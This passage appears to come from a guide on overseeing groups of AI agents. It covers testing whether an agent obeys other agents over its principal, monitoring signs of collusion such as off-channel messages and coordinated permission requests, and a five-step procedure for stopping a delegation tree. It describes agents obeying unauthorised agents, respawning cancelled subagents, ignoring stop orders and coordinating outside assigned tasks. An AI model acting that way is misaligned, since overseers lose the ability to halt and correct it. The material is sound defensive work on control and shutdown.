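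Making agents more obedient is a poor remedy, because they may also obey the other agents in the group. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows anybody. A company can test for the difference with two messages. In the first, Ana tells her agent to stop. In the second, an agent with no authority over hers tells it to drop Ana's task and join in something else. Ana's agent should obey the first message and treat the second as information. The tester can then send the second message from 1, 5 and 20 other agents, because a test with only one sender would not show whether Ana's agent gives in more often as the number grows.

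Supervision during real work also has to cover the whole group. Warning signs include messages outside the approved channels, many agents asking for the same unusual permission, and agents justifying an action by saying others are doing it. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model from the one that runs them, preferably from another family, because copies of one model may all go wrong at once. He also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to contain. However, the experiments may not have reproduced the kinds of ideas that spread in real groups.

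### Stopping a delegation tree

When supervision reveals a problem, someone has to be able to stop the agents. Ending only the top agent may leave its subagents running, so a program outside the tree of agents should take five steps.

1. Block new agents. The program refuses every request to start, restart or resume an agent in the tree, and it clears the queue. Otherwise an orchestrator may treat its cancelled subagents as failures and replace them.
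2. Cancel all descendants. The program finds every agent in the tree and stops it directly, because an agent that has crashed can't pass on the order. Each agent may get a short time, perhaps 30 seconds, to reach a safe stopping point.
3. Withdraw credentials. This stops agents that ignored the order, although some services may accept a credential until it expires.
4. Release locks. This has to wait until the agent that holds the lock can no longer write. Otherwise another agent may start work on a half-changed file.
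5. Record unfinished external actions. The program lists every payment, email and deployment that an agent has requested and marks it as completed, refused or unknown. Someone has to check the unknown ones with the outside service before trying again, since repeating a payment could charge a customer twice.

If the agents may be doing harm, the program should withdraw their credentials as it blocks new agents, even if this leaves work half done. The program also needs its own credential to restore the previous version of a service, because the agents can't do this without theirs.

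Suppose that at 17:12 the release agent requests deployment of Ana's fix. Two minutes later, Ana learns that the fix rejects some valid cards, and she stops her tree of agents. The record could look like this.

| Item | State when Ana stops the tree | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Three log subagents | Running | The program cancels them and marks their reports as unfinished |
| One subagent in the queue | Not started | The program removes it |
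| Test runner | Running a test for Ana's agent | The program ends the test, confirms that it has stopped and then releases the machine |
| Deployment of version 4f2a | Requested, result unknown | The program asks the deployment service, and restores the previous version if the fix is live |
| Message telling customer support that the fix is ready | Sent | Ana sends a correction |

Ben's agent keeps working because it belongs to another tree. The release agent, which serves every team, also keeps working but drops Ana's request. In an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where agents coordinate outside their assigned tasks, stopping one tree may not be enough, so the company also needs a way to stop all its agents at once. This would interrupt a lot of unrelated work, so only a few people should be able to do it, and one of them should always be on duty.

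The order of the five steps is a design judgement, so the company should test it. It could stop a practice tree with 21 agents, another agent waiting in the queue, a lock on the test runner and a fake payment that never receives an answer. The company should mainly measure the time between the order to stop and the last action that any tool accepts. The test fails if this time exceeds the company's limit, if a new agent starts, if the lock becomes free while its holder can still write, or if the payment is missing from the record.
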